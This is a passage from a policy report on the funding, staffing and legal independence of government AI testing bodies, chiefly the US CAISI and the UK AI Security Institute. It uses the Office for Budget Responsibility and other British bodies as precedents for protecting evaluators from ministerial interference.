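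Officials above NIST have also decided who runs the centre. The White House removed its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that when Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned, a department official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. The department expected to name a new director within weeks but had not done so by November. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in, so the only person in a position to argue for the centre's share of NIST's budget was also responsible for the budget of the whole agency.

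The department has also redirected the centre's work. NIST's March presentation listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous abilities, which the centre was founded to do, could fit under secure deployment, but the list doesn't mention it. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down part of its website describing some of the centre's testing agreements, without giving a reason.

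### Staff losses at NIST in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The AI Safety Institute survived, although Fortune (2025) had concluded that it was "effectively done for". But NIST's workforce fell by 17% in the first year of the second Trump administration, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce as a whole, according to personnel data analysed in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026).

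More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, and how they left affects which legal protections could have helped. Only about 80 took the government's "deferred resignation" offer, which paid employees for several months if they agreed to quit, and the data include no completed formal layoffs. The others left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation and retirement. The administration had also frozen hiring in January 2025. New staff made up no more than 2% of the workforce at each science agency Zhang examined, so most of those who left were not replaced.

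Formal layoffs threatened NIST in October 2025, during a government shutdown. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had laid off about 600 people, or 440 by one official's count, and that NIST was among the agencies affected. A judge blocked the layoffs within days, and Congress later blocked them temporarily in a stopgap spending law. Earlier in the year, courts had been less help to employees in their probation period, which typically lasts a year. A court eventually ruled that the mass firing of these employees across the government was illegal, but it did not order reinstatement for many of them. A young testing body is especially exposed to such firings because a large share of its staff will be recent hires.

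The effect of the losses is best measured in the Information Technology Laboratory, which by early 2026 had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Part of its work is to check the encryption in products that the government buys, and the last 30 checks had taken an average of 348 days each. Yet the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. The official in charge said this had happened "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be much shorter with them. A laboratory can therefore lose many staff and still improve on some measures, at least for a while, if it automates work that junior staff used to do.

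None of these counts separates the testing centre from the rest of NIST, so its own losses are harder to judge. ABC News mentions departures but gives no number. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. It had also kept some well-known staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

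That comparison suggests that the cuts at NIST were to blame, but it can't prove it. The British institute has more than three times the staff, and the American centre was already small before 2025. The American centre may also have found flaws that the companies did not credit in public. Most likely, NIST's troubles kept the centre from growing during two years when its work grew quickly. That effect is less dramatic than the collapse people predicted in February 2025, and harder to see from outside.

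### Budgets that protect the centre and shrink the laboratories

For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by $325 million. MeriTalk reported that a House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion. Congress eventually gave NIST about $1.85 billion, but R&D World reported that $662 million of that was earmarks, which is money that members of Congress set aside for particular projects. NIST's own laboratories received $843.9 million, about $13 million less than the year before.

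The fiscal 2027 proposals repeat the pattern for NIST's total budget but not for its laboratories. The administration requested $854 million for the agency, and a House panel proposed $1.3 billion. For the laboratories, however, June slides by NIST (2026) put the administration's request at $729.2 million and the House figure at $725.4 million, which is about 14% less than they have now. The extra money in the House proposal would go to earmarks and other NIST programmes.

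The centre is an exception in this budget request, which adds $17 million for AI and would expand it. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's share at $27 million, well over double its 2026 appropriation. A unit that the government likes can evidently grow while its host shrinks. The centre would still depend on NIST's purchasing, legal and personnel offices, and on the NIST laboratories it is supposed to work with on guidelines.

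None of this money is certain yet. The government has been running on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described negotiations as ongoing. Such laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding level, so the centre's expansion has to wait.

NIST's leaders could give the centre more money without Congress having to act. IFP estimates that they have considerable discretion over about 70% of the account that funds NIST's laboratories. It puts the centre's 2026 resources at about $15 million, which includes the appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan.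 These are an advocate's estimates, but IFP published its method, and the $26 million figure is close to what the administration requested. A NIST director who can move money into the centre can also move it back out the next year, and Congress may hear about it late.

### DSIT and the British institute

DSIT is a ministry and its institute is one of its directorates, so no separate agency stands between the institute's staff and ministers. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023 by reorganising existing departments, which a prime minister can do without an act of Parliament. A later prime minister can merge or split DSIT in the same way, and the institute would move with it.

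Closeness to ministers has helped the institute so far. According to Transformer, it has more influence across government than its American counterpart, feeding its findings into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. This gap is smaller than the one ABC News gives because Transformer includes the American centre's loan.

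DSIT's other work could conflict with the institute's testing. Its ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their technology in public services and the wider economy. The institute tests both companies' models. There is no public sign that DSIT has softened a finding for their sake, but because the institute is part of the department, an official who wanted to do so could apply pressure internally.

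### ETRI and IPA

South Korea and Japan each put an organisation with its own legal personality between the minister and the testing unit.

ETRI is a government-funded research institute, founded in 1976 and best known for its work on telecommunications. A national research council, supervised by the science ministry, appoints its president. ETRI suits engineers because it already has laboratories and computing equipment. But it also develops AI, often with Korean companies, so the safety institute tests a technology that other ETRI staff are trying to sell.

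The South Korean government cut its research spending by about 15% in 2024, and government-funded institutes were among those that lost funding. The AI Safety Institute still opened inside ETRI that year because the ministry wanted it. The government has since restored research spending. As at NIST, a new unit with political support did better than its host, though it is unclear what would have happened to an older unit whose backer had left the post.

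Japan's IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of body that the government created to give public services some freedom from daily ministerial control. The economy minister appoints IPA's president and sets its goals for several years at a time. IPA writes a plan to meet them, the minister approves it, and the ministry grades the results. Within the plan, IPA has a good deal of freedom over how it spends its grant. A minister who wanted to cut the testing unit's funding partway through a period could change the goals, but only in writing. IPA's current period ends in March 2028, and the next set of goals is the obvious opportunity to expand the unit or let it shrink.

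A council of ministries and agencies steers the Japanese institute, while IPA houses its secretariat. This shared control probably slows the institute down, but it also means that no single ministry can easily change its direction.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government said it would soon double the staff of Japan's institute, then a few dozen people, and eventually aim for about 200, roughly the size of the British institute. IPA would have to find these people in a country short of AI specialists, and the plan is only a political commitment. At NIST, by contrast, a hiring freeze unrelated to AI applied to the whole agency.

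### The European Commission

The Commission created the AI Office inside its digital policy department by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act came into force that August and gave the office much of the work of supervising the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and provide access to a model for evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers, in most cases up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

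These duties give the office protection that the other four units lack. The Commission could rename the office or divide it up, but some part of the Commission would still have to do the work and would need people who can test models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed expanding the office's role to cover more AI systems that developers build on their own models.

Placement inside the European Commission protects the testing function more than it protects frank reporting. The Commission is a political body that decides on fines and also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has objected to European technology rules. A damaging test result for an American model would reach people who also have to think about tariffs. The Commission's evaluators may also find it hard to publish anything that could become evidence in a case.

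### Pay and hiring

Testing bodies compete with AI companies for evaluators, so a host's pay rules affect how much testing they can do. At NIST, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP uses this as the typical salary for the centre's technical staff, with a full cost to the government of about $350,000 each, and argues that team leaders would need more. NIST has some special categories for senior scientists that pay above the scale. It can also bring in people outside ordinary hiring. For example, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to come as guest researchers. Other agencies can lend the centre staff or buy evaluations from it.

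These arrangements are quick but temporary, and a researcher on loan may hesitate to publish something that upsets a future employer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the Commerce Department's existing structures cannot provide the flexibility needed. It proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which works for the government under contract and can recruit from the same pool as industry.

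The British institute is still part of the civil service, but it has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 by adding a technical skills allowance to a normal salary. ETRI gained freedom in January 2024, when the government took it and similar institutes off a list of public institutions whose hiring and wage bills it closely controlled. IPA's employees are not civil servants, so it can set its own pay scales, although it has to justify them to the ministry. The AI Office probably has the least flexibility, because changing EU pay scales takes legislation and many of its specialists are on contracts with a maximum length.

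Flexible pay reduces independence because staff know that a department can withdraw a discretionary allowance more easily than a salary on a fixed scale.

### Whether a respected host is worth the dependence

Supporters of placing a testing body inside an established agency argue that the agency's reputation protects it and helps it gain access. There is good evidence for this at NIST. In the June letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd defended the centre partly by calling NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading American AI companies. NIST's long record of voluntary standards also made it easier for a new administration to keep the centre in 2025, because a measurement team looks less like a regulator.

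The argument about access to secrets is weaker for NIST. Its page on the centre gives the centre the lead on "unclassified evaluations", while other agencies received the classified work. The centre coordinates with the intelligence agencies, but being placed in an agency known for measurement evidently did not give it the lead on classified work. The British institute seems to have got closer to the intelligence community more through people and partnerships than through anything DSIT owns.

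Critics reply that the unit also takes on its host's priorities. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State because that aim could conflict with safety. Obernolte's bill would require a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Critics also complain that the unit is too far from senior decision-makers. Reuters reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three of the centre's officials.

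A host department's problems can affect a unit that did not cause them. In August 2026 the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. The new version dropped commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering scientific work, and a provision for independent review, according to a letter to the commerce secretary published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter is about the census and economic statistics, and it is hostile to the department. But the policy covers the department's agencies, including NIST, so the centre's scientists lost a written rule they could have cited if told to hold back a result.

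A respected host seems well worth having in the first few years, which a new institute would otherwise spend on payroll and clearances. It protects candour less well, because the people who can order an institute to stay silent usually have authority over the host too. The administration reportedly told the centre to pause its reports despite NIST's reputation. An extra legal layer like Japan's or South Korea's might at least require such an order to be put in writing, though neither country's institute has yet faced a public test of this.

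Moving the centre to another department would not necessarily protect it from cuts either. The Department of Energy is the most attractive alternative because it has supercomputers, nuclear weapons laboratories and many people with security clearances, but it lost 15% of its staff in the year that NIST lost 17%.

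## British arm's-length bodies and the Office for Budget Responsibility

The standard British alternative to keeping a testing body inside a department is to move its work to an arm's-length body, as Peter Kyle promised in 2024 for the AI Security Institute. How much this would protect the institute depends on the type of arm's-length body, because ministers can close some almost as easily as they can close a directorate of their own department.

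### Three types of body

The British government recognises three types of arm's-length body. An *executive agency*, such as the Met Office, is a distinct unit that legally remains part of its department, according to the official guidance on *Public bodies reform*. A *non-departmental public body* usually has its own legal personality and works without day-to-day ministerial control. A *non-ministerial department*, such as the Food Standards Agency, is a government department that no minister heads. The choice between them should depend on how much freedom from ministers the work requires, according to the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*.

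The table compares these types with the institute's present position.

| Type | Who employs the staff | Who answers to Parliament | How a government closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a department (the AI Security Institute) | The department, as civil servants | The department's minister | Internal decision |
| Executive agency | The department, as civil servants | The department's minister | Ministerial decision, usually without an act |
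| Non-departmental public body | Usually the body itself, as public servants outside the civil service | A minister, for the body's overall performance | An act of Parliament, if an act founded it |
| Non-ministerial department | The body, as civil servants | Usually a minister from a related department | Usually an act, because most have statutory duties |

Turning the institute into an executive agency would do little to protect it. In August 2025 ministers announced that the UK Space Agency, an executive agency of DSIT, would rejoin the department by April 2026, and they didn't need an act of Parliament to move it. Closing NHS England, a non-departmental public body with statutory duties, takes longer. Ministers announced its abolition in March 2025 but needed an act to complete it.

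Even a founding act does not fully protect a body, because Parliament can give ministers a general power to close statutory bodies. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish any body on a long list by order, which takes much less parliamentary time than an act. That power has lapsed, but a government with a majority could create another.

### Three tests for placing work at arm's length

Since 2010 British governments have used the same three tests to decide whether a function belongs at arm's length. They are set out in the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*, and a function has to meet only one of them:

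- It is technical and needs outside expertise.
- It needs absolute political impartiality, in appearance as well as in fact.
- It has to establish facts or figures with integrity, independently of ministers.

AI testing easily meets the test of technical expertise, since the institute recruits evaluators from AI companies and universities. It also has a good claim under the test about facts, because whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is a factual question, and people will trust the answer less if they suspect that a minister has edited it. Its need for absolute political impartiality is more debatable, but DSIT has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so critics could mistake a favourable result for industrial policy.

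Meeting a test makes a proposal eligible, but the Cabinet Office guidance treats a new body as a "last resort". A department must first consider doing nothing, using an existing body or a contractor, and keeping the work in-house. Cabinet Office ministers and the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, must then approve a costed business case. New bodies must also set up at least 60 miles from central London unless they get an exemption. This rule would be awkward for an institute whose staff work mainly in London.

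### What the law gives the Office for Budget Responsibility

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is probably the best British precedent for a technical body that publishes findings ministers may dislike. It forecasts the economy and the public finances, and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, the limits it sets on its own borrowing and debt. Before 2010 the Treasury made these forecasts, and the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, made the final decisions on them. The new chancellor, George Osborne, set up the OBR by executive decision in May 2010, and Parliament established it in law the following year.

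The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR to produce forecasts at least twice each financial year and to assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts once a year. The OBR must publish these reports and lay them before Parliament, whereas Obernolte's bill in the US Congress would leave publication optional. The Treasury receives a copy of each report but has no power under the act to withhold it.

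The act gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does this work. The Treasury can issue guidance in a public document called the charter, but the guidance must not cover the OBR's methods. The current version, HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), allows the OBR to consult the Treasury about a draft but does not require it to do so.

This discretion is limited because the OBR must take account of the government's stated policies and may not consider what other policies would do. The rule keeps it out of party politics, but lets ministers improve a forecast by making promises. A House of Lords committee complained in April 2026 that governments can meet the debt target with promises they never keep, according to WiredGov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026). A similar rule for AI testing might require evaluators to assume that a developer's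 promised safeguards will be in place when a model is released.

The OBR also has a legal right to any departmental information it reasonably needs, and it can require officials to explain that information. Under the charter, when the Treasury estimates what a policy will cost, the OBR reports whether it agrees, disagrees, or has had too little time or information to judge. A department that withholds or delays figures therefore risks having the OBR say so publicly.

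### Appointments and dismissals

A chair and two other members of the Budget Responsibility Committee lead the OBR's work. The chancellor appoints them for five years, renewable once, but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. Osborne wanted this veto so that there would be "absolutely no doubt" about the OBR's independence, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

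The chancellor can dismiss a member of the Office for Budget Responsibility only on listed grounds, such as misconduct, bankruptcy or more than three months' absence from meetings. One ground is breaking the terms of appointment, and the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* allows the chancellor to add to those terms. A chancellor who wanted to remove the chair could perhaps add a term that the chair was bound to break. The Treasury Committee must also consent to the dismissal of any of the three leading members, which is a more reliable protection.

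The governing party normally has a majority on the committee, and in September 2026 seven of the 11 members were Labour MPs. The veto therefore works only if some of the government's own backbenchers will use it, although even a loyal committee would probably ask a chancellor to publicly explain a dismissal.

### Money and review

The OBR's funding has much weaker legal protection than its leaders do. The act lets the Treasury pay it whatever the Treasury "considers appropriate". The promises about its budget are in other documents, which a government can change more easily.

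| Protection | Where it is written | What a government needs to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish, right to information, choice of methods | The 2011 act | A new act |
| Treasury Committee's consent to appointments and dismissals | The 2011 act | A new act |
| A budget that always extends at least three years ahead | The charter | A new draft from the Treasury and a vote in the Commons |
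| A separate line in the Treasury's budget request to Parliament | The framework document | A revision by the Treasury after consulting the OBR |

The framework document, which HM Treasury (2019) drew up with the OBR, also lets the OBR send Parliament its own memorandum about its budget, so it would be difficult to cut that budget quietly. But the document has no legal force, and the Treasury can reopen the OBR's budget whenever the Treasury's own spending limits come up for review.

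The OBR's budget is small. A Treasury letter from March 2018, attached to the framework document, set it at about £3.05 million for 2018–19, including £333,750 reserved for work on Brexit, then £2.75 million and £2.78 million for the next two years. The final year's figure was only "indicative" because the government had not yet set its own spending plans for that year. Without the Brexit money, the budget rose by about 1% a year, which was less than inflation at the time of the letter. A multi-year budget can therefore give a body certainty while slowly reducing what it can afford.

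The 2011 act gives stronger protection to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Its head, the comptroller and auditor general, is an officer of the House of Commons who serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only by a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A commission of MPs reviews the office's budget request and can change it, while the Treasury only gives advice. A similar arrangement would protect a testing body very well from DSIT and the Treasury. However, it might distance the body from the intelligence agencies and ministers it works with, and AI companies would have to deal with an officer of Parliament when they share unreleased models.

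At least once every five years, the OBR's non-executive members must also appoint an outside expert to review its reports, and the OBR must publish the result. The third review came out in February 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025). Because the non-executive members choose the reviewer, ministers cannot easily use the review to punish the OBR. The reviews also partly address the worry that an independent body will keep making the same mistakes.

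### The mini-budget and the fiscal lock

The duty to forecast twice a year is binding in practice. The government cancelled its November 2019 Budget because of a general election, and the next Budget was on 11 March 2020, three weeks before the end of the financial year. The OBR would have broken the law by producing only one forecast that year, as City AM's *Cancelled Budget forces OBR to run two forecasts in two days* explained. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, commissioned a limited second forecast for 13 March in a letter published as HM Treasury's *Publication of a second OBR forecast in 2019-20* (2020). The second forecast would have given readers little new information, but the government does not seem to have considered missing the deadline.

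The law left a gap by letting the chancellor choose when to commission forecasts. On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under the new prime minister Liz Truss, announced about £45 billion a year in tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had offered to prepare one, but Kwarteng declined. Two weeks before the announcement, he had dismissed Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, who had signed the OBR's framework document and its 2018 budget letter.

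None of this broke the 2011 act, since the OBR could still produce its two forecasts later in the financial year. But the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to protect pension funds. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later, and Truss announced her resignation six days after that. The missing forecast was only part of the cause, since interest rates were rising worldwide and pension funds had made risky investments. But it suggested to investors that the government did not want anyone to check its figures.

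Labour's response was the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, known as the fiscal lock. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the Commons, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast that takes account of it. If the Treasury does not, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own estimate of the cost as soon as it can. The charter sets the threshold at 1% of GDP in any one year, now about £30 billion, which the mini-budget would have comfortably exceeded. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, but the OBR can step in if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

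Under the fiscal lock, ministers can no longer stop the OBR from giving its opinion simply by not asking for it. A chancellor can still announce anything, and ministers who ignore the lock face no penalty.

### The early release and the empty chair

On 26 November 2025, outsiders could open the OBR's forecast on its website about an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented her Budget. An inquiry led by the OBR's non-executive members found that the OBR had uploaded the file to a guessable web address. Richard Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December.

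This was an accident, but it exposed a drawback of the OBR's independence. The OBR ran its own website, partly to show that it was separate from the government, so a body with a budget of a few million pounds a year had to secure some of Britain's most market-sensitive documents. The inquiry did not have time to examine earlier forecasts in depth. James Murray, a Treasury minister, told MPs that the government would examine them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025). This put the Treasury, which the OBR scrutinises, in charge of examining the OBR's security.

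Hughes resigned three days after the OBR published a letter showing that it had told the Treasury before the Budget that the government was on course to meet its main borrowing rule. Reeves's opponents used the letter to accuse her of exaggerating the problem to justify tax rises. There is no public evidence that ministers forced Hughes out because of the letter. But the Treasury Committee's veto covers only dismissals, so it would not protect a chair whom ministers privately pressed to resign.

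The committee also could not make the Treasury fill the vacancy quickly. The Treasury did not begin recruiting until 20 February 2026, as an MP pointed out at a Treasury Committee (2026) hearing in June. Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economics professor at Imperial College, later in June, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026). The committee consented in July. It complained that the Treasury had taken more than six months to offer a name, and warned that a future committee might refuse to hurry.

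The OBR's two remaining leaders ran it jointly in the meantime, according to its annual report for 2025–26. Under the 2011 act, a vacancy does not affect the validity of what the OBR does. A testing body with a single director would be more vulnerable to a departure, as the American centre has been since Chris Fall resigned.

Parliament also changed the OBR's duties in 2026. According to the OBR website, it now has to judge only once a year whether the government is on course to meet its main fiscal target, although it still publishes two forecasts. The change fits the government's plan to hold one major Budget a year, but it also halves the number of times the OBR must announce that a chancellor is missing a target. The effect is probably small, because economists can compare the other forecast with the target themselves, but the change shows that a government with a majority can weaken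 a reporting duty without changing the rest of the act.

The OBR still delivers unwelcome news. On 28 October 2026, the day of John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, it reported that conflict in the Middle East had cut the government's margin against its fiscal rules by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion (Investment Week, *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock*, 2026). A month earlier, the Treasury Committee had told politicians to stop blaming the OBR for their own difficult decisions (Investment Week, *MPs warn policymakers to stop using OBR as scapegoat*, 2026). The OBR has kept publishing for 16 years, despite a chancellor who bypassed it, a serious mistake of its own and seven months without a chair.

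### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

The act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), passed in February 2022, bars ministers from dissolving the agency by regulations for ten years. Regulations are laws that ministers draft under an existing act, and Parliament usually approves them after a short debate and without changing the text. ARIA funds scientific research that is likely to fail but could be very valuable if it works. Ministers thought the agency would need years to show results, and worried that their successors might lose patience and close it first.

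ARIA's ten-year protection from closure is weaker than it sounds, because Parliament can repeal the agency's act at any time. After the ten years, ministers will also be able to close ARIA by regulations, a shortcut that the 2011 act does not give them for the OBR. Without the clause, ministers would not have this power at all. The clause's main value is probably political, since a government that closed ARIA early would have to explain why it was breaking a recent promise. Labour kept ARIA after winning the 2024 election, but there is no sign that it wanted to close the agency, so the clause has not really been tested.

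ARIA's act also leaves its funding to ministers, who "may" give it grants. But the act gives ARIA freedoms that would help a testing body compete for staff and computing power. Its employees are not civil servants, it has unusual latitude to set pay, and it is exempt from the ordinary rules on public procurement.

ARIA is a poor example of openness, however. It is outside the Freedom of Information Act and has no duty like the OBR's to publish findings. Ministers can also give it directions on national security grounds, which could seriously limit a body that tests whether AI models can help with weapons and hacking.

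### How well the OBR's design fits AI testing

Much of the OBR's constitution would transfer easily to an AI testing body. A statutory ban on guidance about methods would stop ministers from telling evaluators to drop a test or raise the score at which a model counts as dangerous. The Commons science and technology committee could hold the veto over hiring and dismissing the director. The Treasury Committee remarked that Osborne's argument for a veto might apply to other independent bodies with government-appointed chairs. The OBR answers directly to Parliament for the contents of its reports, while the chancellor answers for the rest of its business. Under the same arrangement, a technology secretary could truthfully tell an AI company unhappy with its results that the government had no power to change them.

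The OBR also offers a helpful precedent for staffing. It is a non-departmental public body, but unlike most such bodies it employs civil servants and acts on behalf of the Crown. The AI Security Institute could probably leave DSIT and become the same kind of body while its evaluators remained civil servants, although the government would still have to approve their pay.

The analogy between the OBR and an AI testing body fails most clearly on access. The OBR has a right only to information held by ministers and departments, which is enough because the government knows its own tax receipts and spending plans. The same right would give an AI testing body whatever officials knew about a model, most of which would have come from the developer, but it would not give the body access to unreleased models. For that, the body would have to rely on companies' goodwill unless Parliament gave it power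 over them, as the EU has done with its AI Office.

An AI testing body also has no scheduled event like the Budget to report on. The OBR knows months ahead roughly when it must report, and people would notice if it didn't. AI companies release models when they choose, and may give evaluators a few weeks to test a model or no time at all. A law could require a general report on the most advanced models twice a year, but the public might have been using a dangerous model for months before the report came out.

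Parliament could partly address this problem with a rule like the fiscal lock, requiring the testing body to notify a committee whenever a company released a leading model without giving the body enough time to test it. The body could do this without the company's cooperation, and its notices would make missing tests visible, as the 2024 act does for missing forecasts. The notices would also show which companies were cooperating, and some might respond by cooperating less.

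The government borrows from investors who read the OBR's forecasts, so a chancellor who undermines the OBR may have to pay more interest. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026), in *The OBR*, cite evidence that independent fiscal institutions help to lower government borrowing costs. This gives a chancellor a self-interested reason to keep the OBR even when it irritates them. It is less clear who would object if a technology secretary suppressed an AI evaluation, and the secretary would face no comparable penalty, at least until something went wrong. The OBR's record may therefore overstate how well the same legal protections would work for AI testing.

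The OBR also finds out within a few years whether its forecasts were right, and has to publish the comparison. Warnings about dangerous capabilities are harder to check. If a testing body warns that a model could help with a biological attack and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the developer may have fixed the problem in response. This makes it easier for a minister to call the body alarmist than for a chancellor to call the OBR inaccurate.

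Secrecy is also a harder problem for an AI testing body than for the OBR. A forecast is safe to publish once the chancellor has spoken, but some AI findings could help attackers for as long as people use the model. A duty to publish would therefore need an exception, and the testing body, rather than a minister, should probably decide when to use it.

The Treasury can promise the OBR three years of funding without much affecting its other plans, but the same promise to the AI Security Institute, which costs tens of millions of pounds a year, would tie up far more money. The institute's need for computing power is also much harder to predict than the OBR's need for economists.

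### The case against another arm's-length body

The current government has been trying to reduce the number of arm's-length bodies. In April 2025 Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister, told departments to justify each of their more than 300 bodies or see it closed, merged or brought back in-house. The aims included saving money on duplicated work and returning important decisions to ministers, whom voters can hold responsible. Taking the AI Security Institute out of DSIT would run against this policy, which may help explain why Kyle's promised bill never appeared.

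Some objections are practical. A separate body needs its own board, accounts, auditors and computer systems, and the early release of the OBR's forecast showed the risk of a small organisation running such systems alone. The institute might also lose influence. It can now take an alarming result straight to its ministers, whereas an outside body might have to wait for a meeting. Reorganisation could also disrupt a working team to guard against ministers suppressing its findings, which none is known to have done.

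McFadden's objection about democratic control applies much better to a body like NHS England, which spent most of the health budget, than to one that only tests and reports. Under the Cabinet Office guidance, an arm's-length body cannot take decisions that belong to ministers. An independent testing body could tell the government that a model was dangerous, but ministers would still decide what to do.

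The Institute for Government's *When should public bodies exist* (2023) criticises the official tests as badly suited to a modern state. In its summary of the report, the London think tank adds that the "last resort" rule has led governments to abolish useful bodies and has damaged the morale of staff at the others. The report proposes new tests, including whether a public body could do the job better than another structure, according to Public Sector Executive's *Report proposes new tests for creation of public bodies*. Supporters of the AI Security Institute could argue that its findings would carry more weight with foreign governments and the public if DSIT did not control it, but they would have more trouble showing that independence would make it better at testing models.

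One of the think tank's examples is the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils until the government closed it in 2015. Private firms took over the work, and the system slowly broke down. Only about 1% of councils and other local bodies published audited accounts on time for 2022–23. The Labour government has since decided to create a Local Audit Office to repair the damage. It was preparing the legislation in the same year that McFadden asked departments which of their bodies they could do without.

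## Fixed terms and limits on dismissing leaders and staff

The British chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the leaders of the Office for Budget Responsibility. The directors of the American and British AI testing bodies have no comparable protection. Congress may no longer be able to provide it, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of dismissal rule that had protected many American agency heads since 1935.

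### What each device does

A *fixed term* sets the date on which an appointment ends. The director need not leave when the government changes, and outsiders can easily notice an early departure. However, a fixed term alone does not limit dismissal.

On a board with *staggered terms*, members' terms end in different years, so a new government cannot replace everyone at once by waiting for terms to run out. A *party-balance* rule caps the number of members from one party, usually at a bare majority. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress applied both to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. But such a cap doesn't require a president to appoint anyone from the other party.

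*Legislative consent* gives legislators a say in who gets the job. The Senate votes on the director of NIST but not on the director of the testing centre inside it, so the Commerce Department could choose two directors for the centre within one month in 2026.

*For-cause protection* allows dismissal only on specified grounds, which in American law are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It is the only one of these devices that directly stops a president from dismissing a leader over an unwelcome report.

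*Civil service protection* covers the staff. To dismiss a career employee who has finished probation, an American agency must generally give notice and reasons, consider any reply, and defend its decision if the employee appeals.

### How many seats one president fills

Suppose a testing body has a five-member board with five-year terms, one of which ends each year. If nobody leaves early, a president can fill four of the five seats during four years in office. The president's appointees gain a majority with the third vacancy, between two and three years in. If the body instead has a single director with a four-year term, the president chooses the whole leadership with one appointment. That appointment may come on the president's first day in office or near the end of the presidential term, depending on when the previous director started.

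| Design | Seats one president fills in four years | When the president's appointees have a majority |
|---|---|---|
| One director, four-year term | 1 of 1 | Whenever the previous director's term ends |
| Five members, five-year staggered terms | 4 of 5 | Between two and three years in |
| Seven members, 14-year staggered terms, as at the Federal Reserve | 2 of 7 | Not within four years |

If board members serve evenly spaced terms of *T* years, a president fills about 4/*T* of the seats in four years, regardless of the board's size. Five-year terms therefore delay a president's control of the board but don't prevent it. Terms would have to be longer than eight years to keep a one-term president from filling half the seats.

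Staggered terms only help if members can serve them out. A president who can dismiss members at will can empty all five seats on the first day in office.

### The Commissioner of Labor Statistics

Erika McEntarfer had a four-year term as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official American jobs figures. The Senate confirmed her in January 2024 by 86 votes to 8. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed her that day and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the numbers.

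She had little legal basis to sue. The law says the commissioner serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and it lists no grounds for removal. American courts have long read fixed terms as allowing early removal. In 1897 the Supreme Court let a president remove a federal prosecutor partway through a four-year term, and in 2017 Trump dismissed James Comey as FBI director less than four years into a ten-year term.

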